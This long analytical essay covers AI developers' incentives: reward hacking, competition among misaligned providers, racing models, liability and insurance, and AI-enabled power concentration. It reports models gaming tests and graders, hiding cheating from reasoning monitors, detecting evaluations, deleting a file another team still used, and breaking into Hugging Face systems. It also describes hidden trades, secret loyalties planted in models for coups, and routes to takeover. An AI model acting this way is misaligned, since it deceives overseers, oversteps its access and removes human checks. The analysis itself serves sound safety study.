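This kind of cheating plausibly originates in training. User ratings and program tests are only stand-ins for what a developer wants, so a model can get a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. When reward hacking works during training, training reinforces it. Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, collects many recent examples. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. It judged that the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out in 63%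 of the successful attempts.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tried to tell whether a model was pleasing its grader or following instructions. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to hold particular beliefs about what its users, its developer and its grader preferred, then gave it tasks where human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. Asking a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 test by the evaluator METR, the cheating rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. It rose to 95% when the testers asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

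In Toronto, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he puts the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued in Toronto that training from human ratings rewards a model for a high score and doesn't teach it to help people. They called the method a temporary fix.

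Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would be useful for the next few generations of models. But his personal judgement was that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human.

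Customers will pay to avoid being cheated, but a developer can satisfy them by removing only the cheating they see. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to hack its rewards and also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human ratings then made the model behave well in chat but not in more complex tasks. Rogero describes a similar danger with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors can catch cheating, but if developers also use them to set the training score, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down.

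Better public information would let customers reward more thorough work. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company.

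The gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce visible cheating when they try. But buyers can't tell from it how often an agent will cheat on their own work. Opus 5.5, for example, cheated about 30% of the time on peralice's benchmark, seven times its rate on Gray Swan's.

### The case that alignment is arriving anyway

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, argued in late 2025 that ordinary methods were largely achieving intent alignment. In his view, models had become better at doing what their developers intended as they were trained more and more on imperfect measures, whereas the older theory predicted that hard training of this kind would give them aims of their own. He thinks models learn what people consider good and bad from the text they first train on, so later training needs only to push them towards the good, and each aligned model can then help supervise the next.

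Garriga-Alonso interpreted some well-known failures as obedience. In one experiment, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade on inside information and hid it from its managers. He pointed out that the managers had put the model under heavy pressure to make money, so it may have guessed that they wanted the trade. The behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged it. He accepted that reward hacking occurs, but saw less of it than he would have expected and thought each release reduced it. He concluded that people should turn to other problems, including the welfare of digital minds and the danger of one person taking power permanently.

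Critics answered that models misled them every day. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document. ChatGPT couldn't read the scan properly and invented quotations that looked like just what he wanted. Others called this an ordinary error, since a made-up quotation will resemble the one requested. Another critic cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even though the prompt told it to report the problem.

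The evidence since then is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is what Garriga-Alonso would predict. But in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. The studies Rogero compares differ on whether more capable models cheat more often. The best models may now score so well because they have become more honest, which would mean that ordinary commercial training is producing most of the alignment needed. They may instead have become better at recognising tests, in which case the same scores would be a bad sign. peralice's result is an early reason to take that possibility seriously.

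### Competition among misaligned providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal reply, proving that under certain conditions competition can protect the user even if every available system is misaligned. In the paper's model, the user has to choose an action without knowing some relevant fact. Several AI systems have information about that fact, and each provider has its own preferences about what the user does.

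The main condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' preferences comes close to the user's own. In symbols, for every action and every state of the world,

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's utility, which measures how good an outcome is for her, and each U is a provider's utility. The weights w can't be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the permitted error.

The researchers give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each company's system adds 0.2 to the value of its own product:

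| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the doctor | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Value to the system from X's maker | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Value to the system from Y's maker | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two systems | 0.6 | 0.7 |

X's maker wants the doctor to choose the worse drug. But the biases balance, and the average differs from the doctor's values only by a constant 0.1, so the condition holds exactly.

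Competition among the providers makes it unnecessary for the doctor to calculate this average. Suppose any one provider could lead her to the best choice by sharing its information fully. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its strategy, so each must already do at least as well as it would if she made the best choice. Averaging the providers' utilities with the same weights gives the doctor's own utility, apart from the constant and the small error, so she must do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system.

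Collina and colleagues also prove versions with weaker requirements. In one, the user answers the systems honestly and usually picks the better option. In another, she evaluates every system, then uses only the one that serves her best, much as a company might run a trial and then sign a single contract. This second version needs no further assumptions about how the information is distributed.

Their experiments test whether suitable combinations exist. In one, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for a human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The researchers had another model rephrase the prompt 100 times to create 100 slightly different AI judges. The best weighted combination of these judges matched the "human" substantially better than any single judge. They found the same with film ratings and real people's answers to opinion polls. The best combination can never do worse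 than the best single judge, since it can put all its weight on that judge, so the size of the improvement is the meaningful result. The researchers also simulated a simple version of the market in which the user picks one system, and the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

The result would fail if all the providers were biased in the same direction. If X's maker sponsored every system the doctor could use, no weighting would remove the bias. Commercial models may share biases even without a sponsor, because their developers train them on similar data and human ratings. Rephrasing one prompt 100 times probably produces errors that cancel out more easily than those of different commercial models.

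The theory also assumes that the user knows how each system will behave, or can measure how well it serves her, and that providers don't change the behaviour they have chosen. A model that acts differently when it detects a test would make her measurements unreliable, and providers can change a system quickly, as OpenAI did when it altered GPT-4o's personality for all users in two days. The guarantee covers only the user's own utility, so it does not protect people harmed by what she does with the advice. Competition will also help a user who wants flattery find a system that provides it, such as a ChatGPT user in April 2025 who wants to hear that her café is a brilliant idea.

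## Catastrophic accidents: losses the developer does not bear, and the race to be first

A developer that caused a disaster would itself lose a great deal. Customers would leave, victims would sue and the company's shares might become worthless. Governments might stop it and its competitors from operating. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan kept nearly all its reactors shut for several years. In the worst case, the company's leaders would die along with everyone else.

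Some of those leaders say they would like to go more slowly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

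The wish to stay alive gives a leader reason to avoid a catastrophe, but it leaves his interests far from everyone else's. Suppose a founder's shares would gain $1 billion if the company released its next model first, and rushing added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that killed everyone. On selfish grounds, the founder should take the gamble unless he values his own life at more than $1 trillion. The other eight billion people would face the same added risk without owning the shares. The founder has even less reason to hold back if he thinks a rival would take the same risk anyway.

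### The company's stake and the public's loss

Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. A disaster that killed all 340 million Americans would cost $3,400 trillion at $10 million per death, the value of a statistical life used in the United States. The company's value is about 0.05% of that.

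Nobody could ever collect $3,400 trillion, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. But the gap opens well before extinction:

| Disaster | Loss | Largest share a $1.75 trillion company could bear |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | $20 billion | 100% |
| 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | 100% |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 17.5% |
| Death of everyone in the United States | $3,400 trillion | 0.05% |

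A safeguard that costs a tenth of the expected harm it prevents could save the company money if the disaster would kill a million people, but not if it would kill every American. Reducing the probability of the second disaster by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion to Americans and $1.75 million to the company's shareholders.

Even these shares are upper limits, because a court would first have to hold the company responsible, and much of the company's value might vanish in the disaster. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that young AI companies' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and the skills of employees, who can quit. Victims could recover little from the sale of such assets.

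Anthropic's prospectus also describes losses from the shareholders' side. About 30% of it, some 69,800 words, concerns risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it treats catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents as possible losses to Anthropic and leaves out the harm to everyone else. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants the company to publish a second document on risks to the public. He notes that Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects.

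A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission is weak evidence about how much Anthropic cares about anyone else. Chakravorti also expects shareholders to eventually bear some of the public's costs, though that depends largely on the courts.

### Liability and insurance

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Under strict liability, a company must pay for any accident it causes, even if it was careful, so it will weigh the cost of care against the damages it expects to pay. If an accident would cost $10 trillion and the company has $1.75 trillion, it ignores the other $8.25 trillion and takes too little care.

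The result is less bleak under negligence, where a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. A company that meets the standard owes no damages, so even one that couldn't pay them in full may find it worthwhile to do so. Suppose the required care costs $1 billion, and a company that skips it has a 1% chance of ruin. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, the expected loss from skipping it is $17.5 billion, so it takes the required care. For a startup worth $50 billion, the expected loss is only $500 million, which is less than the care costs, so it skips it.

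There is good evidence of the problem in polluting industries. Trout cites studies that find it among companies with large environmental liabilities. Trout also cites a study in which compulsory insurance helped. When Texas required oil and gas producers to post bonds or buy insurance, some small producers with poor environmental records left the market, and contamination fell.

Trout doubts that this is the main distortion among large AI developers. He considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. In mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, he thought such a bill could plausibly bankrupt it. Anthropic is now worth about thirty times as much, so $20 billion is little more than 1% of its value. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently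 if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. His view is plausible for accidents of that size, but no developer could pay the damages from a disaster that killed millions.

Liability law for large AI accidents is mostly untested. In the United States, ordinary accident law applies by default, and courts have decided almost no relevant cases. Courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with its industry's usual practice, so a developer may escape liability if all its competitors were equally careless. When many companies' AI agents interact to cause a disaster, victims may be unable to show whose agent was responsible.

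Recent laws change this only a little. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it caps fines at $1 million per violation. The European Union's revised product-liability rules cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. They let injured people claim without proving negligence, but those people must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

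An insurer can make a company pay for a risk before the accident happens. If it estimates a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, it would charge $200 million a year, ignoring overheads. A new safeguard that halves the chance would cut the premium by $100 million, so the developer has reason to spend up to that much on the safeguard each year. This works even for a developer that could never pay $20 billion itself, as long as the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. Otherwise insurance can make matters worse, because a company that has passed on a risk has less reason to reduce it.

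A company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay, so Trout wants governments to require insurance. His preferred rule would apply to catastrophes at a few major developers and would bar them from insuring through their own subsidiaries. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers. Each would then help pay for the others' carelessness, which would give it a reason to inspect them. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, makes the same suggestion and adds that a mutual could fund shared safety research.

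By contrast, Trout expects little from an insurance requirement that covers many small accidents up to about $100 million. Customers already push developers to avoid many of these accidents, and existing policies probably cover most of them. Insurers avoid the largest losses. Their policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

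Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research. He describes several problems with his proposal. Insurers have handled dangers they anticipated, such as nuclear accidents, reasonably well, but have done badly with those they didn't, such as the attacks of September 2001. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers the whole industry might prefer low safety standards, since higher ones would expose its customers to more claims. Nobody can insure against extinction, and twenty billion dollars would cover only 0.2% of the loss from a million deaths, so insurance would reduce the risk of larger disasters mainly where they share causes with smaller ones.

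### Gan's model of the race

A developer that delays also risks letting a rival get ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much the developer could lose as a result. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. It chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers, and keeps to that split throughout. A larger share for capability research means an earlier finish, but working more slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches its most dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe happens, each developer has a valuable business, and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing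 earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it.

When all the developers run at the same pace, one of them accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| V | risk removed if every developer takes one more month | depends on the pace |
| N | number of developers | 3 |
| r | cost of waiting a month for the final payoff | 0.25% |
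| κ | how much each month of head start improves the odds of the prize | 0.075 |
| π | the prize as a share of the industry's final value | 0.5 |

At this value of κ, a developer wins the prize 55% of the time if it finishes a year ahead of two rivals that tie with each other, and a third of the time if all three finish together.

The formula comes from comparing what one developer loses by waiting with what it gains. Waiting a month lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Only a third of the danger comes from its own research, so slowing down alone removes only a third of V. That third must be at least 2.75%, so V must be at least about 8.3%. The formula gives the same answer, since 3 × 0.25% is 0.75% and 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 is 7.5%, which add up to 8.25%.

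If a common rule made all three developers slow down together, no developer's chance of winning the prize would change, and the industry would count the full reduction in risk. It would accept another month of delay whenever V was at least r, which is 0.25%.

These percentages are amounts of cumulative hazard, the sum of the danger in each month, not percentage points of probability. If the chance of survival is 25%, subtracting 8.3% (0.083) from cumulative hazard raises that chance to about 27%. Subtracting 0.25% (0.0025) raises it to only 25.06%, and the delay would still be acceptable under the common rule.

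| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one developer slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Each developer is also less willing to wait when there are more of them. To wait another month, each requires a risk reduction of 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Competition therefore raises the danger in Gan's race, whereas it usually raised spending on safety in Tsoy's market for customer-service chatbots.

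The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model. He took them, and the number of developers, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then chose κ so that racing developers would settle on that share. From these inputs, the model estimates how the outcome would change under other rules.

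The gap narrows if the danger is smaller. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, the racing requirement falls to 1.7% a month and the common rule reduces the probability to 3.8%. The prize then accounts for 44% of the gap between racing and coordination on average, compared with 65% in the main case. The rest arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates. Below a starting probability of about 12%, no value of κ can produce the assumed race.

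The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress. Without that progress, delay would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's main case racing developers would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. A critic of pausing who thinks researchers learn mostly by working with stronger models would therefore expect much less benefit from the 69 months than Gan does.

Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoff. His coordinated developers can cut research almost to nothing for nearly six years because they lose no sales by doing so. Real investors would presumably object, since better models bring in more money. But computing power used for research can't serve paying customers, so including revenue could slow research in some cases.

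The common rule in this model maximises the developers' joint payoff and ignores the public's losses. The developers still reduce the risk from 75% to 6%, because they would lose a lot in a catastrophe and lose little by waiting. In this model, competition therefore explains far more of the danger than the developers' failure to count other people's deaths, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that they lose little by waiting.

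### Other models of racing

Gan builds on earlier work, including *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and decides how much safety to give up for speed. Skill and speed together determine the winner, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. More teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger. Knowing more about their own and each other's abilities can also increase it, because teams then take greater risks.

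Those teams make a single decision and can't respond to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of that knowledge. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Each company can race, or it can go slowly enough to keep its technology from getting ahead of safety knowledge.

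Unlike Gan's model, this one counts profits throughout, so it includes the profit lost by going slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that profits would grow by 4% a year if both companies raced and by 2% if both went only as fast as safety work allowed. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the two companies together gain from restraint only when that risk is above 2% a year. Below that, they would race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. Companies will accept more risk when profits grow faster with better technology.

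Above that level, each company still has to worry about the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies always race when the danger is low, and pace themselves without any government telling them to when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, and so would making the companies bear some of the public's losses, which the model leaves out.

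Openness helps here because a company that can see its rival speed up can respond, so the rival gains less by cheating. In the 2016 model, by contrast, information about abilities did harm. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if companies keep their strongest systems hidden for a while before release. Trust also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops can't start again, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company suspects the other will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both continue until disaster strikes, although each would rather stop if the other did.

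These mechanisms have a little experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and also reacted to their opponent's previous choice. This suggests that people respond to a race roughly as the theory predicts, but a simplified game can't show how a board would act with the company's future at stake. Governments may feel similar pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

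### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Hassabis, Altman and Musk expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

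The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, does not limit the speed of AI development. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

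The companies have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

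Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits might lead developers to do more safety work. In the model, if all three raised safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The developers would offset part of the benefit by responding to the lower danger with more capability research, which would rise from 50% to 75% of computing power. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower the probability to about 4%.

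Auditors may be able to do more than Gan's model implies. The model doesn't include secrecy, and Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that companies would find restraint easier if they knew what their rivals had built. An auditor with access to unreleased systems could tell them. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from the audits.

Gan expects that a voluntary promise to go slowly would collapse, since each developer could gain by breaking it. A binding promise might conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish rules about research and safety from agreements about prices or sales, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

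### Safety spending and promises

Outsiders know little about how much developers spend on preventing catastrophes. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue, but that figure does not separate safety from capabilities. Separating them would be difficult, since a developer could reasonably count training from human feedback as either. Gan's figure of 5% for safety is an assumption.

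In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers thought safety research should have more or much more priority. When the question's examples included everyday harms such as biased decisions, the total stayed about the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that work on catastrophes is especially neglected. The evidence is indirect because respondents gave opinions about priorities, not budget figures.

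The companies' promises are easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Trout also cites press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities, or ran them only after releasing the model.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 it kept a related promise by adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Those protections block a narrow range of requests, so they probably cost Anthropic few sales, while a pause would have cost it far more. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even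 if its competitors did not, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace.

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Racing models predict changes like these, but competition may not have been the only cause, since both companies also say they have learned more about which safeguards work.

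### Would one accident discipline the whole industry?

A bad accident at one developer could hurt all of them, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. Airlines, for example, lose passengers after a fatal crash. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, public opposition and new regulation reduced the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its expansion. The companies realised they were "hostages of each other," in a phrase Trout quotes.

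Nuclear plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and sends them report cards. The industry's mutual insurer covers only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. The institute once helped force out a plant owner's senior executives by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the system an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself.

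But it took an accident to produce this system. The plants already had liability insurance in 1979, and since 1975 the law had required all their owners to share the cost of a major accident at any one plant. This shared liability had not led the owners to police each other. The regulator's power to withdraw a plant's licence helped make the later system work. AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout says it has a very long way to go before it resembles the nuclear institute.

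Shared reputation also gives each developer an incentive to leave accident prevention to the others. Suppose there are five developers of equal value, and an accident at any one would reduce the value of all five by 30%. The developer that could prevent the accident bears a fifth of the industry's loss but the full cost of prevention. If it considers only these two amounts, it will buy a safeguard only if each dollar spent saves the industry at least five dollars.

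The public also has to notice the accident, blame AI for it and survive it. So far, smaller incidents have had little visible effect on sales. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Sales might have grown faster without the break-in, and a disaster with many deaths would bring a much stronger reaction. But a developer watching its competitors in 2026 would have had little reason to think customers punish a near miss.

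## Power concentration: who pays for limits on those who control AI

An accident costs the developer at least part of its value. Power concentration, in which a few people, companies or states gain control over others who can no longer check it, may cost the developer nothing, because those who gain are often its customers or owners. It also doesn't require the AI to malfunction. In the landlord example, the tenants suffered because the agent did what its user wanted and did it well. A president who wants to identify the judges, journalists and army officers likely to oppose him also gets more from an agent that works carefully and raises no objections.

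*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, covers cases like this, where the technology behaves as its operators intend. It also cautions that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought give the most detailed explanation of this kind in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Nobody has ever seized a country alone, because a coup needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running, and other armed units to stand aside. Any of these people can refuse, and rulers know it. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need to persuade them.

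Replacing people with AI would also make a coup plot easier to hide. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it. The plot then has about a 37% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to know, the chance rises to about 99%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. In the most overt, a head of state or a general replaces personnel with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces were reluctant to intervene.

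The head of an AI company could instead build secret loyalties into its models. Such a model would work normally for customers and pass their security tests, then serve the company's head once it was running something important, such as a fleet of military robots. When AI does most of the research on new AI, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors, and few people would be able to notice. Evidence that models can recognise tests makes secret loyalties harder to rule out.

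Finally, even without hidden training, a few executives or officials could keep the strongest system for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until nobody could stop them.

Customer demand supports only some limits on the people who control AI. An army has good reason to pay for proof that its robots aren't secretly loyal to the head of the company that built them, but much less reason to pay for robots that would disobey its own commander-in-chief, who may prefer a supplier that leaves out that limit. And if a developer's executives keep a system to themselves, it has no customers to demand limits.

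The three researchers want developers to make their systems refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. They say these measures should be in place before AI can substantially help with a coup.

A rule against helping with coups costs an AI developer little as long as hardly any customers want that help. Under the principles Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. The principles apply to Anthropic's general-access models, but the company also makes specialised models, some of them for national-security customers. It would cost the company far more than such a rule does to share a system that gives it a lead over its rivals, or to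 let outsiders search its training for signs of tampering.

No one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It also depends on the plotter trusting his AI to obey him. A ruler who replaces his army with machines has few people left to protect him if the machines pursue aims of their own. Better methods of controlling AI would reduce that danger for everyone, but they would also remove one of the plotter's reasons to hesitate before attempting a coup.

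### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and decide what to buy, and partly because they need people in order to function. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which historically gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights.

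If AI does most of the work, governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing what people earn and spend. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 40% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies come to supply 90% of revenue and taxes on people only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%.

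The police and the army are another check, because the people in them can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could replace many of these people and make it easier to find the organisers of a protest before it starts. Governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt it, such as cutting costs, reducing petty corruption and keeping up with other countries. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on laws and for carrying them out, and voters would find the results harder to understand or challenge.

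Each step can be profitable, and every system involved can be intent-aligned. A company that replaces its call centre with AI agents saves money, and the agents do what it wants. The replacement also slightly reduces the bargaining power of workers elsewhere, which is an externality because the company doesn't bear that loss. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. The companies that gain business can then spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

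*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has not stopped so far, but if it did while employers and armies still needed people for important work, those people would keep some leverage.

Retired people are perhaps a better counterexample, because they do little paid work and no fighting, yet have a lot of influence in most democracies through their votes. That suggests political rights can outlast economic usefulness. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to retire one day, and the state still needs those people's cooperation. The main dispute is whether votes would still have force in a country where nobody's cooperation was needed, and no historical case closely tests this.

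### Market power and politics

A developer can gain political influence without planning to. Dominance is profitable because a company with no close rival can charge more without losing its customers. In Gan's model of the race, half the industry's final value goes to a single winner.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites work by Korinek and Vipra, who find that economies of scale in computing power, data and talent push the market for the most capable models towards a few companies. It also cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and motive to acquire political power, which then protects its market position. The study's measurements show even more concentration further up the supply chain than among developers, so some of the strongest positions belong to suppliers of chips and materials, and to the governments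 that license their exports.

Developers and their backers already spend heavily on politics. In 2025 a group of technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This spending shows that a developer can afford to help choose its regulators, though it doesn't amount to one company controlling the government, because the sums are tiny beside the companies' revenues and the donors disagree with one another.

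*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues from economic history that market leaders seldom last, and predicts that AI will both strengthen existing leaders and help new companies challenge them. Competition may well remove a company that merely charges too much, but it gives less protection against a company that uses a temporary lead to change the law, or against a government that buys from several competing developers and uses their products to watch its citizens.

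### Who resists a monopolist

Large customers dislike depending on a supplier who could turn a product against them. A bank that suspected its coding agent of sending information to the developer would stop using it, and the developer would probably lose much of its business after one proven case. This gives developers a strong reason to keep their own staff from tampering with models. The incentive is weaker if the tampering is hard to detect, since customers can only punish tampering that they or an auditor could find.

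Competitors and governments also resist the concentration of power in one AI developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI of their own, so none of them has to depend on a single developer. Competition authorities can block mergers, and foreign governments that fear an American monopoly can support developers at home. But a government can also take control of a powerful company's technology, which transfers the power to the government instead of dispersing it.

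Open-weight models spread capability most directly. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He estimates that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These figures are based on benchmark scores, and the gap varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

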